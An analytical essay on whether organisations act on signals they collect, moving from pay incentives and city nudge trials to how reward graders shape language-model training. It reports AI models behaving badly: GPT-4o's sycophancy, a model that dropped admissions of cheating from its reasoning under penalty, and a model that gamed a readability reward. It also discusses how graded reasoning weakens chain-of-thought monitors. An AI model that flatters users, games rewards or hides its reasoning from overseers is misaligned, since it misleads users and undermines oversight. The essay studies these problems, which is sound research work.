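In *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, an update of a 1975 article, Kerr (1995) observes that people find out which activities earn rewards and then do those things, or pretend to, often neglecting everything else. He complains that organisations often reward something other than what they want.

One of his examples, retold in Stollak's *Politics and Work* (2012), compares American soldiers in two wars. In the Second World War they went home when the war was won, while in Vietnam they went home when their tour of duty ended. Soldiers in both wars wanted to get home, but winning got them there sooner only in the first.

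Another example is an insurance company that wanted its staff to pay claims accurately. It measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Underpaid customers complained but overpaid ones generally kept quiet, so employees learned to pay when in doubt. Annual pay rises did little to correct this, since outstanding employees got 5%, nearly everybody else got 4%, and grossly negligent ones got 3%. However, anyone who was absent or late three times in six months lost the whole rise. Kerr concluded that the company was rewarding attendance while hoping for performance.

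Overpayments failed the first of the four conditions for a signal to have an effect, because nothing in the process recorded them. The process recorded good work, but this changed an employee's pay by only one percentage point. Absences were easy to count and cost the employee four or five points.

The employees in these examples respond sensibly to their incentives, so the folly must lie with whoever designed the rewards. Kerr blames, among other things, a fascination with objective criteria and too much attention to behaviour that is easy to see. This supports the routine view, because what an organisation already counts often determines what it rewards. But a mismatch is not always a mistake. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, reply that organisations, including some Kerr criticised, frequently have to serve two contradictory goals at once.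 A hospital that hopes for thorough care, for example, might reward speed because its doctors' professional pride already makes them thorough.

### What an optimal contract would use

Economic theory sets a much more demanding standard. Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, considers an employer who cannot see how hard an employee works and has to base pay on results. The employee dislikes both effort and risk. Holmström asks when a further signal, beyond the result, would allow a better contract. His answer, now known as the informativeness principle, is that the best contract uses every signal that provides information about effort not available from the other signals.

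With only two levels of effort, high and low, the best pay w for a given combination of signals satisfies

1/u′(w) = λ + μ × (1 − f_L/f_H).

Here f_H and f_L are the probabilities of that combination when effort is high and when it is low. The term u′(w) is how much the employee would value one more pound at that level of pay. It falls as pay rises, so the left-hand side rises with pay. The positive constants λ and μ set the general level of pay and the strength of the incentive. Pay is therefore higher for combinations that a lazy employee would be unlikely to produce.

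Suppose that hard-working agents at the call centre get a good customer rating 80% of the time and lazy ones 40%. Hard-working agents pass a supervisor's spot check 90% of the time and lazy ones 60%, independently of the rating. If the value of money to the agent is logarithmic, the left-hand side is w, and the best pay is as follows.

| Rating | Spot check | f_L/f_H | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Passed | 0.24 / 0.72 = 0.33 | λ + 0.67μ |
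| Good | Failed | 0.16 / 0.08 = 2 | λ − μ |
| Poor | Passed | 0.36 / 0.18 = 2 | λ − μ |
| Poor | Failed | 0.24 / 0.02 = 12 | λ − 11μ |

The spot check affects pay whatever the rating was. But if the spot check were only a copy of the rating with random copying errors, pay would depend on the rating alone. Given the rating, those errors would be equally likely for hard-working and lazy agents, so their probability would cancel out of f_L/f_H. The rating would then be what statisticians call a sufficient statistic. The copied forecast of rain had no value of information for the same reason.

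A signal can also belong in the contract even if it is uninformative about effort on its own. Suppose an oil executive's hard work adds 30 million to profits, and a high oil price also adds 30 million. A profit of 30 million could then come from a hard-working executive when the oil price is low or a lazy one when it is high. The owners can't infer effort from that profit or the oil price alone, but they can from both together. A contract that leaves out the oil price makes the executive's pay depend on luck, and an executive who dislikes risk will want higher pay in return.

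An extra signal can never make the best contract worse, because the employer is free to ignore it (Duke University lecture slides, 2025). This assumes that the signal costs nothing to collect and that employees cannot manipulate it. The informativeness principle also has a technical limit, because a signal that detects a slight drop in effort adds little if the employee's real temptation is to do nothing at all. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* notes that many economists regard the principle as the most robust result in this field, and examines it without the original proof's simplifying assumption that only small changes in effort need to be considered.

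In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) describes his move from such narrow models towards ones in which employees have several tasks and firms use many instruments besides pay. If a teacher's test results are measurable and pupils' curiosity is not, a strong bonus for test results draws effort away from curiosity, so a fixed salary may be better, even though the test results are still informative about effort. This weakens the principle as a test of whether an organisation is irrational, and also gives an economic account of Kerr's examples. Gibbons quotes Holmström's later conclusion that it is sometimes best "not [to] use pay for performance at all".

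### Paying executives for luck

Chief executives' pay is a good test of the principle because companies can easily look up oil prices and their competitors' results. In a 2000 working paper, *Do CEOs Set Their Own Pay?*, published in 2001 as *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan asked whether boards use this information to remove the effect of luck from pay.

They defined luck as a change in a company's performance that comes from observable events outside the executive's control. They measured it using the price of crude oil for oil companies, movements in exchange rates for industries exposed to foreign trade, and the average performance of the company's industry. They first estimated how much of each company's performance these events predicted. They then estimated how much pay changed with the predicted part, and compared this with how much pay changed with performance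 in general.

Chief executives' pay responded about as much to a dollar gained through luck as to any other dollar. For oil companies, a 1% rise in shareholders' wealth raised the chief executive's pay by 0.3 to 0.4%, whether or not the oil price had caused the rise. If boards had filtered out luck, gains due to luck would have had no effect on pay.

In the sense used here, boards respond too little to the oil price, even though pay rises and falls with it. If the oil price had been higher and profits the same, a board that filtered out luck would infer that the executive had contributed less and would cut the bonus, but a board that looks only at profits would pay the same. Pay under such a board follows the oil price because the oil price affects profits and the board doesn't correct for it.

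Better-governed companies rewarded executives less for luck, by roughly a quarter to a third where a large shareholder sat on the board. Executives who received share options tended to give up some other pay in exchange at well-governed companies, but little at poorly governed ones. Bertrand and Mullainathan conclude that the theory of optimal contracts fits well-governed companies better, and that executives at poorly governed ones have largely captured the process that sets their pay.

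This is evidence against the idea that decision-makers will use a useful signal because the owners would benefit. It is weaker evidence that routine decides. An executive who controls the board has a strong reason to let luck raise their pay in good years, so the explanation still involves incentives, but the executive's rather than the owners'. Some of the pattern may also have an innocent explanation, because when oil is expensive, rival companies may bid more for experienced oil executives, and a board may have to match them. It is not obvious why this would affect companies with a large shareholder less, but governance was not assigned at random, so those companies may have differed in other ways.

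### Cities and their own experiments

A sharper test would use organisations that have no obvious reason to ignore a signal and have gone to some trouble to obtain it. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) studies 30 American cities that fit this description. Between 2015 and 2019, the cities ran 73 randomised controlled trials with a national "nudge unit", a team that applies behavioural research to government. Typically, a city assigned residents at random to receive its usual letter or message, or a redesigned one. The researchers later asked the 67 city departments involved whether they had adopted the redesigned version.

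The departments had adopted the new version in 27% of cases, and the strength of the evidence did not strongly predict which ones. Where the trial suggested that the new version did worse than the old, departments adopted it 25% of the time, according to a passage quoted in Collins (2024), *The illusion of evidence-based nudges*. Features of the city, such as its administrative capacity and whether the employee who worked on the trial was still involved, did not strongly predict adoption either.

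The strongest predictor of adoption was whether the trial had altered a communication the city already sent. Departments adopted about 67% of changes to existing communications but only about 12% of new ones. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this mainly to inertia. If a department sends a tax reminder every spring, the improved wording can stay in the template and go out again as a matter of routine. A new reminder stops after the trial unless somebody decides to continue it and fits it into next year's work.

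Cost could also explain the difference, since a new letter needs paper and postage. But DellaVigna and colleagues found the same pattern for electronic messages, which cost nothing extra to send. Staff time might still matter, because somebody has to maintain the list of recipients, but its effect is hard to separate from that of inertia.

If the 73 trials were split into two equal groups, the margin of error for the difference in adoption rates would be about 20 percentage points. The study therefore cannot rule out an effect of evidence on adoption, but any effect is probably much smaller than the 55-point gap between existing and new communications. That gap is too large to be chance, but the cities chose which trials to build on existing letters, and they may have done so for the services they cared about most.

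DellaVigna and colleagues asked researchers and practitioners to predict what would affect adoption, and both groups expected evidence to matter more than it did. In these cities the evidence was recorded, relevant and addressed to the department that had asked for it, so on most accounts the organisation ought to have responded.

### The withdrawn update to GPT-4o

AI companies also select among candidates, since they train several versions of a model and release one. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users by flattering them, endorsing their doubts or encouraging their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how the release happened.

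Some of the trouble arose in training, where OpenAI had added a reward based on users' clicks on a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose the main reward scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, and the new reward scores the flattering answer 1.5 points above the frank one. The total now favours flattery by half a point, although the main grader detects flattery as well as before.

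The candidate then went through several checks.

- **Automated evaluations** of such things as mathematics, coding and personality generally looked good. None of those that OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy.
- **Safety evaluations** could block a release, but mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users.
- **A/B tests**, in which a small share of users receive the new version and the company compares their reactions with those of other users, suggested that people liked it.
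- **Expert testers**, who spend time talking to each new model, were less happy. Some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style.

OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on the testers' impressions, when the measured results were positive. It released the update because of users' reactions in the A/B test, and later called this the wrong decision.

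*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* article, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four employees said that users who received the chosen candidate, known internally as HH, were more likely to return to ChatGPT each day. The accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees said that the team responsible for the model's tone had set up a channel on the company's messaging system to discuss it. Both could be true if the discussion never became part of the formal test report, which would be a good example of routine keeping out a signal.

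The people who decided on the release considered the testers' impressions and went ahead. In this case, vague unease counted for less than a favourable number. This doesn't show that OpenAI's process was unresponsive to its testers in general, since a tester who had called the model dangerous might have stopped the release.

An advocate of the incentive view would say that OpenAI wanted people to use ChatGPT and chose the version that people used more. This is probably partly true, since Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that daily and weekly return rates had become an important measure by then. But the company also had a strong interest in avoiding public embarrassment, and its procedure gave no definite weight to the best warning it had, the testers' unease. We know only with hindsight that the warning was right, and OpenAI has not published how often its testers object to models that turn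 out to be fine.

Afterwards, OpenAI committed to treating behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release, based on qualitative signals even when A/B tests look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, promised to give more weight to expert testers, and planned an optional early trial for users who want to give feedback. In its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily instead.

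These changes alter which results can stop a release, which is where an effect should appear if the routine view is right. It is harder to judge whether practice changed as much as policy. The chief executive, Sam Altman, described even the version that OpenAI restored in April as too flattering, but that version had gains in mathematics, science and coding that the company did not want to lose. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August, validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

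The retirement of GPT-4o also leaves the question open. OpenAI tried to retire the model in August 2025, but quickly restored it for paying users after they protested. It retired the model on 13 February 2026, citing declining use. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that officials had also found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain. If both reasons are true, an outsider cannot tell whether either would have been enough alone.

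### When unused information still has a use

Information may be valuable without ever changing a decision, but only under fairly specific conditions. Recordings of calls may keep agents polite even if nobody listens to them, a thick file may reassure investors, and a report nobody reads now may be what the company needs in three years.

Information deters people only if they believe that somebody might act on it. Suppose an agent gains the equivalent of £2 by cutting short a difficult call, and the manager checks one recording in a hundred. A penalty of more than £200 would deter an agent who cares only about the average outcome. If the manager checks one in a thousand, the penalty must exceed £2,000. If the manager never checks, no penalty is large enough once the agents find out. Deterrence therefore involves a signal that the organisation would respond to, but which seldom takes a value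 that calls for a response, rather than one it would ignore whatever it contained. Deterrence also changes how the agents behave, and so changes the candidates from which the organisation later selects.

Information should reassure people only if it would have been harder to produce had things been going badly. A company with hidden debts will struggle to obtain clean audited accounts, so investors learn something from seeing them. Almost any manager can commission reports at the company's expense, so a pile of them is weak evidence of the manager's competence, even if it impresses people. Information can also falsely reassure the people who collected it. OpenAI wrote that it thought it had all the right ingredients in place, including A/B tests, automated evaluations and expert reviews, but its measurements had not covered the relevant behaviour.

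Information is useful later only if somebody keeps it, remembers that it exists and can find it while there is still a decision to make. A city that runs a successful trial of a new letter could start sending it several years later, but the low adoption rate for new communications suggests that this rarely happens. The GPT-4o testers' remarks later helped OpenAI see what its other tests had missed and change its rules, but by then the update had already reached ChatGPT's users.

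An outsider often cannot tell whether a file that nobody has opened for years still deters people or has no effect. The two cases differ in what would happen if the file's contents changed, so researchers who run audit experiments alter the record themselves and see whether anyone reacts.

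## How to test which signals have an effect

Researchers can alter a training record, much as they alter a job application, and see what changes. The tests differ in how much of the process they cover. Those that need the least computation measure changes in one score at a time, while those that need the most repeat a whole training run.

### Changing one signal

Some developers try to keep their graders from responding to a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. If that reasoning affected the score, training could teach the model to write reasoning that looks good instead of reasoning that shows what it is doing. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes a way to find graders that respond to the reasoning. The developer picks training attempts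 at random, changes only the reasoning in each, and has the grader score both versions. If the scores differ, the grader responds to the reasoning.

This test applies the counterfactual definition directly. It keeps the question, the answer and the grader fixed. It requires no training, so a company can run it on every grader it uses.

A language model acting as grader may score the same text differently each time. Redwood Research expects that an automatic check could still detect differences larger than this random variation. The developer can measure the variation by scoring unchanged attempts twice. Suppose the two scores of an unchanged attempt differ with a standard deviation of 0.28, while the scores before and after the change differ with a standard deviation of 0.30. If the random variation is independent of the change, the change accounts for a standard deviation of √(0.30² − 0.28²),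 or about 0.11.

The average difference in this example could still be zero, because the change might raise some scores and lower others. The average can also be nonzero when the signal has no effect on training. If a grader adds 0.1 to the score of every answer that comes with reasoning, deleting the reasoning lowers every score by 0.1, but such a uniform bonus has no effect on a GRPO update. Both the average and the spread of the differences are therefore worth reporting.

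Deleting a block of reasoning is easy, but changing only how cheerful an answer sounds is hard. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in reward models, which are trained to score answers roughly as people would. When they had GPT-4o rewrite texts to change one attribute, it also corrected spelling mistakes.

To test whether a rewrite's unintended changes affect the score, researchers added typing errors only to film reviews that began with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, and the new version scored −5.6, so the reward model appeared to penalise an opening vowel by 2 points. But when GPT-4o rewrote its own version to begin with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6, so the 2 points evidently came from the corrected spelling.

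Reber and colleagues therefore compare the first rewrite with the second, since both contain the rewriter's corrections. With this method, the estimated effect of the opening vowel stayed close to zero however many typing errors they added. The method works if the rewriter makes the same kinds of unwanted change in both directions, and if the effect of those changes on the score doesn't depend on the attribute under test. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost only about $60.

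Comparing the average scores of long and short answers, without rewriting any of them, is even less reliable, because long answers differ from short ones in many other ways. Reber and colleagues found that, on several leading reward models, such comparisons gave much larger estimates of the effect of length than their own method did. They suggest that the well-known "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artefact of how people measured it.

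### What a null result shows

A test with few pairs can easily miss a small effect. To detect a given average shift, a test needs roughly

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × standard deviation of the paired differences / shift)²

pairs. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the shift if it exists. This chance is the test's statistical power. Suppose the scores run from 0 to 1 and the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.3. Detecting a shift of 0.01 then takes (2.8 × 0.3 / 0.01)², or about 7,100 pairs. A shift of 0.1 takes only about 71.

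Suppose the developer tests 1,000 pairs instead and finds an average difference of 0.002. The standard error is 0.3 / √1,000, or about 0.0095, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.017 to 0.021. The average effect of the reasoning text is probably no larger than about 0.02, but the developer cannot conclude that the grader ignores it.

Whether 0.02 is small enough depends on how much training follows, because a small effect on each score can add up over a very large training run. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, which discusses OpenAI's investigation of graders that had seen reasoning text by mistake, estimates that a signal's influence on training is proportional to the standard deviation of its effect on the reward, divided by the standard deviation of the whole reward. If that ratio is 1%, ten million training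 attempts would change the reasoning about as much as 100,000 attempts in which the reward depended only on that signal. The estimate assumes a plain policy gradient with small steps, and Redwood expects the leading companies to know much more about how this works in practice.

An average over random attempts can also hide a rare but strong reaction. Redwood Research imagines a model that mentions power-seeking goals in 0.1% of its reasoning texts, and a grader that lowers the score only for those. Even if the grader takes away a full point each time, the average shifts by only 0.001, and detecting that would take about 700,000 pairs. A developer who suspects such a reaction can insert a passage about power into a few dozen texts, where a one-point drop would be obvious, but can't test this way for reactions they haven't thought of.

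### Removing the signal and retraining

To find out whether a signal affects the result of training, a developer can train two copies of a model from the same checkpoint, with the same questions and settings, but withhold the signal from the grader in one run. Engineers call this an ablation. It covers more than the single-signal test because the update rule and the model's starting habits also affect the result.

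Random variation is a bigger problem here, since each observation requires a training run. Suppose the accuracy of otherwise identical runs varies with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. With one run of each kind, the difference in accuracy would have to exceed about 5.5 points to be distinguishable from chance. Detecting a true difference of 1 point with 80% power would take about 63 runs of each kind. Hardly anyone can afford that many for a large model.

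The outcome measure also limits what an ablation can detect. According to Redwood Research, OpenAI reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, but not GPT-5.4 Thinking, and compared scores for how well monitors can detect problems from a model's reasoning. Such a score could stay the same even if the model stopped mentioning one rare but important thing.

Removing a signal can understate its influence if a close substitute remains. Suppose the call centre removes customer ratings from its appraisals, but the manager still reads the complaints, which contain almost the same information. The same people may get promoted as before, even though promotions had depended on the ratings. To detect this, the company would have to compare promotions with both signals, with each one alone and with neither. Ten signals have 1,024 such combinations, so in practice it makes sense to remove closely related signals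 together.

Training can also act through a substitute to change a part of the output that the grader never sees. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes a model that was penalised in training for admitting in its answer that it had cheated in a certain way. The model then left the admission out of its reasoning too. A developer who tested only whether the grader read the reasoning would have missed this effect.

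An ablation can also overstate a signal's importance. If the signal is one of several rewards, removing it reduces the spread of the total reward, and GRPO then scales up the remaining spread. This gives the other rewards more influence, which causes some of the difference between the runs with and without the signal.

### Randomising the reward

A developer can keep the reward but break its connection with the answers. They train one copy of the model on the real rewards and another on coin flips or shuffled real rewards. Both copies get the same questions, update rule and number of updates, so the difference between them shows what the information in the rewards contributed.

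Shuffling the rewards within a group keeps a little information about correctness. If two of a model's eight answers to a question are right, shuffling still produces two advantages of +1.73 and six of −0.58, but assigns them to the answers at random. If all eight answers are right, or all are wrong, shuffling changes nothing and the question produces no update. Training therefore still concentrates on questions that the model sometimes gets right. Replacing the rewards with coin flips removes this remaining information, but it also spreads the updates over nearly all the questions.

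Comparing the model before and after training with real rewards would not be enough, because random rewards alone can raise accuracy at some checkpoints.

Mao and colleagues use random rewards to estimate a checkpoint's "reachability", the highest expected performance that any of a fixed set of training procedures can attain from it within a given budget. They prove that random rewards carry no information about which answers are correct, but the proof covers only the reward. A researcher who uses test results to decide when to stop training can still introduce that information.

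A developer can test one component of a reward in the same way, by shuffling that component's values among the answers in a group and leaving the other components in place. Unlike an ablation, shuffling preserves the spread of the component's values.

### Nominal and effective weights

When a score is a weighted sum, anyone with the past scores can examine it without an experiment. A component's nominal weight is the number the procedure multiplies it by. Its effective weight is the share of the total's variance that it contributes.

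Suppose the call centre's appraisal consists of a supervisor's rating and a customer rating, each with a nominal weight of 50%. The two ratings are independent, with standard deviations of 2 and 10 respectively. The supervisor's rating contributes 0.5² × 2² = 1 to the variance of the total, and the customer rating contributes 0.5² × 10² = 25. Their effective weights are therefore 1/26 and 25/26, or about 4% and 96%. The agents' ranking will follow the customer ratings almost exactly. To make the effective weights equal, the company would have to give the supervisor's rating a nominal weight of five sixths.

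If the components correlate, each one's effective weight also includes its covariance with the others. *CorrGRPO* shows that the same breakdown is exact for any finite group of answers if the variances and covariances are calculated from the same answers with the same divisor. With equal nominal weights, the two ratings give these results.

| Correlation between the ratings | Effective weight of supervisor's rating | Effective weight of customer rating |
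|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −7% | 107% |
| 0 | 4% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 89% |

Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011) point out in *Ratings and rankings* that a negative share of a variance makes little sense. They prefer to measure the fraction by which the variance of the total would fall, on average, if one component were held constant. When the relationship is linear, this is the squared correlation between the component and the total.

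Suppose a dean assesses her staff by adding up their scores for publications, teaching and administration, with equal weights. If the three scores are independent and have variances of 7, 1 and 1, their squared correlations with the total are 0.778, 0.111 and 0.111. The dean can make these equal by rescaling the scores to the same variance. But if teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 with each other, their squared correlations with the total after rescaling are 0.657 each, compared with 0.227 for publications.

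By this measure teaching matters almost three times as much as publications, but by effective weight (39% against 23%) it matters only 1.7 times as much. If one lecturer's teaching score goes up by a point, the total rises by a third of a point, the same as for an extra point for publications. The first two comparisons depend on how scores vary across the whole staff, and someone who wants to predict who will come top needs figures of this kind. The third describes what would happen if one signal changed, which is what a lecturer needs to know when deciding where to put in effort.

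Paruolo and colleagues examined six published indices, including the United Nations' Human Development Index and two university league tables. The nominal weights hardly ever matched the components' importance. In most cases, because of correlations among the components, no set of positive weights could have produced the importance the developers had stated. Examiners face the same problem. *The achieved weights of examination components* notes that the parts of an exam rarely contribute equally to the final results.

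Variance can also come from noise. *Nominal Weights in Multivariate Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 2016) gives an example of an exam with 100 multiple-choice questions and 4 written ones, weighted so that the multiple-choice part makes up 60% of the range of possible scores. That part supplies 58% of the variance in candidates' average scores over many versions of the exam, but only 32% of the random error. The four written questions produce the other 68%. In reinforcement learning, random error in a reward makes single updates erratic but mostly cancels out over many updates, so a noisy reward has less lasting influence than its share of the variance suggests.

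### Effective weights in reinforcement learning

In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) derive the effective weights of rewards under GRPO. If the rewards are independent, the correlation between each reward and the advantage is the reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total reward. For two rewards with standard deviations of 2 and 10, the correlations are about 0.20 and 0.98. Their squares are the rewards' shares of the total variance, about 4% and 96%.

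Ichihara and colleagues also trained language models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. For a Japanese model called Sarashina, the readability scores varied more than the accuracy scores throughout training. GRPO raised its readability from 0.70 to 0.86, while its accuracy fell from 0.66 to 0.62. A Llama model trained with GRPO ended up writing no Japanese. In one example, it answered in simple English and scored 0.99 for readability. When the researchers normalised each reward separately, Llama's accuracy rose slightly instead of falling, and GPT-4o-mini preferred its translations to the untrained model's 68.8% of the time, compared with 35.6% after GRPO.

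For GRPO, the relevant variance is how much a reward varies among answers to the same question, regardless of how much it varies between questions. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) applies this to language models that judge reasoning, where a judge's scores add almost nothing to the ranking if they are nearly the same for every attempt at a problem.

A reward with a tiny weight can dominate in the same way. Suppose every attempt in a group fails the main task and gets a main reward of 0, but half of them earn a bonus of 0.1. After normalisation the advantages are +1 and −1, and they would be the same if the bonus were 0.01. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) proves that when one term supplies nearly all the spread in a group, its coefficient cancels out. A developer who reduces the weight of an unwanted bonus may therefore see no change until other rewards begin to vary too.

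### Weights behind people's decisions

People seldom write down a formula for their decisions, but researchers can estimate one through policy capturing. They collect many decisions and the information available for each, fit a formula that predicts the decisions, and compare its weights with those the decision-makers say they use.

In *A Case Study of Graduate Admissions*, Robyn Dawes (1971) applied the method to 384 applicants to the psychology department at the University of Oregon. His formula used only their test scores, undergraduate grades and the quality of their college. With a cut-off on this formula, the department could have rejected 55% of the applicants without rejecting anyone the committee had admitted.

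The committee may also have considered other information, such as the letters of recommendation it had. If students with good grades tend to get good letters, some of the letters' influence will appear in the formula as the influence of grades. Researchers can avoid this by inventing cases in which the signals vary independently, though people may treat invented applicants differently from real ones.

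The weights estimated from people's decisions often differ from the weights they say they use. Slovic and Lichtenstein (1971) reviewed such comparisons and found that people tend to overestimate how much they rely on minor pieces of information and underestimate how much they rely on a few major ones. Asking the call centre's managers what they look for would therefore be a poor substitute for examining their decisions.

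Matched applications avoid the problem of correlated signals because the researcher assigns the signal at random. In the best-known example, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented CVs. They gave each CV a name common among either white or black Americans. Employers responded to 9.65% of the CVs with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with black-sounding names. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 1.7 to 4.7 percentage points, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

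The researchers also varied the quality of the CVs. A better CV raised the response rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white-sounding names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for black-sounding ones. How much employers responded to CV quality therefore seems to have depended on the name. A test that varied only the names would not have shown this.

Like GPT-4o's rewrites, changing the name on a CV may change two signals at once, because a name can suggest social class as well as race. The experiment also measured invitations rather than job offers. We can learn little from it about any single employer, since each received only a few CVs.

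### From the grader to the policy

Even a perfect test of a grader does not show what the policy learned. The video game agent's reward depended only on the coin, as a single-signal test would have confirmed, but the agent learned to run to the right. Reber and colleagues likewise acknowledge that it is unclear how a reward model's sensitivity to an attribute carries over to a language model trained with it.

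The attribute may hardly vary among the answers the model tries, something that usually accompanies it may be easier to learn, or the model may have had the habit before training began.

The remedy is to also run the single-signal test on the trained policy, changing its input to see whether its answers change. Soubki and colleagues did this with the hints in their arithmetic problems. Changing what a model believes about its reward is harder than changing a hint, but Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) attempt it in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*.

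### Which tests to run first

A developer should start by reading the inputs the grader actually receives. Redwood Research suggests checking 100 at random. If an error affects 8% of all inputs, the chance that none of the 100 contain it is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. If it affects one input in 10,000, the same check has only about a 1% chance of finding it. Both figures assume that the reader knows what to look for.

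The next step is to calculate effective weights for each group from the rewards already recorded. This takes almost no work and shows which components are currently driving the updates. A component that does not vary now is still worth a single-signal test because it may vary later, as the call centre's clean disciplinary records might.

Single-signal tests should come before any retraining, because repairing a grader takes far fewer resources than retraining a model. The tests should start with random attempts, then use cases written to provoke the strongest reaction. If neither shows an effect, the developer can compare the largest effect the tests could have missed with the amount of training planned. This comparison is unnecessary if the grader never receives the signal, and the remaining risk is then that another input conveys the same information.

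Retraining is worthwhile when a plausible effect would matter and tests that use less compute cannot rule it out. The developer can train one set of models with the signal, one without it and one with it shuffled, using the same random seeds for each set, and then test the resulting policies. Using a smaller model reduces the compute needed, but a null result may not apply to a larger model that behaves differently at the start of training.

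In an organisation, it is easiest to begin with past decisions. Matched applications take up the time of people who haven't agreed to take part, so they are better saved for signals whose effects can't be separated using past decisions, such as an applicant's grades and the letters that praise those grades.

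## Does a grader that can see something respond to it?

A grader may receive a piece of text without the text affecting any of its scores. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that some of their graders had been able to read chains of thought that the companies had meant to leave ungraded. Both companies could count the training attempts involved, but finding out whether the reasoning had affected the scores was much harder.

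### Why developers leave the reasoning ungraded

Developers read a model's chain of thought to catch problems that its answers don't reveal. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), this can be far more effective than watching only the model's actions and outputs. For example, a model might write in its reasoning that it plans to cheat on a programming task, then submit code that looks normal. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) uses the word "monitorability" for how reliably a monitor can detect such behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

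Grading the reasoning can spoil it as evidence. If a grader lowers the score whenever the reasoning mentions cheating, training may make the mentions rarer but not the cheating. Like a held-out test, the chain of thought is informative only as long as it doesn't feed back into training. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists accidental leakage of reasoning into grading among several threats to monitorability.

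Companies differ in how much they depend on a model's reasoning text as evidence. In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic has "little confidence" that any leading model's reasoning text gives a complete picture of how the model reasons. It relies on the weaker claim that a model probably can't do sophisticated step-by-step reasoning about something its text never mentions.

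Some researchers grade reasoning deliberately. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) trains three models of 4 to 24 billion parameters to test whether several training methods, including reinforcement learning with a large language model as judge, can make reasoning easier to monitor. In the accidental cases, nobody had decided what the graders should reward in the reasoning.

### What the two companies disclosed

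Anthropic reported in April 2026 that a technical error had given reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. An episode, or trajectory, is one complete attempt at a task. The affected tasks involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of STEM problems. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Redwood Research gives the 8% figure for all three models.

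In some cases the reward code included preference models, another name for reward models. If a program only compares the last line of an answer with a stored solution, its score doesn't depend on the reasoning, even when the reasoning is in the file it receives. An engineer can confirm this by reading the code. A preference model calculates its score from all the text it receives, so an engineer has to run a test to find out how much the reasoning contributes. The 8% covers both kinds of grader. Anthropic wrote that it did not know whether the error had significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning.

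OpenAI discovered its own problem after it built a system that automatically detects such errors and ran it on past training. The affected graders were language models that read transcripts and scored them. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of trajectories. It is unclear whether that means 1.5% of all the reinforcement learning or of only one part, so Redwood Research cautiously assumes it applies to the whole.

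Organisational routine best explains how the graders got access. In its essay on the Anthropic incidents, Redwood Research speculates that many groups were building training tasks in parallel, and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them for this mistake. Anthropic had already found a separate error of the same kind in Opus 4.6, which affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, concentrated near the end of training. Redwood estimates that one person could have built a fairly reliable check in a couple of weeks. The essay also praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem, which shows how little outsiders can learn about a company's graders until the company discloses something.

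### OpenAI's two lines of evidence

OpenAI concluded that the grading was unlikely to have had substantial effects. According to Redwood Research's review, OpenAI's first line of evidence was a comparison of scores from a grader that could read the reasoning and one that couldn't. The two agreed about as often as two graders that both lacked access but had slightly different prompts, so access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the rewards.

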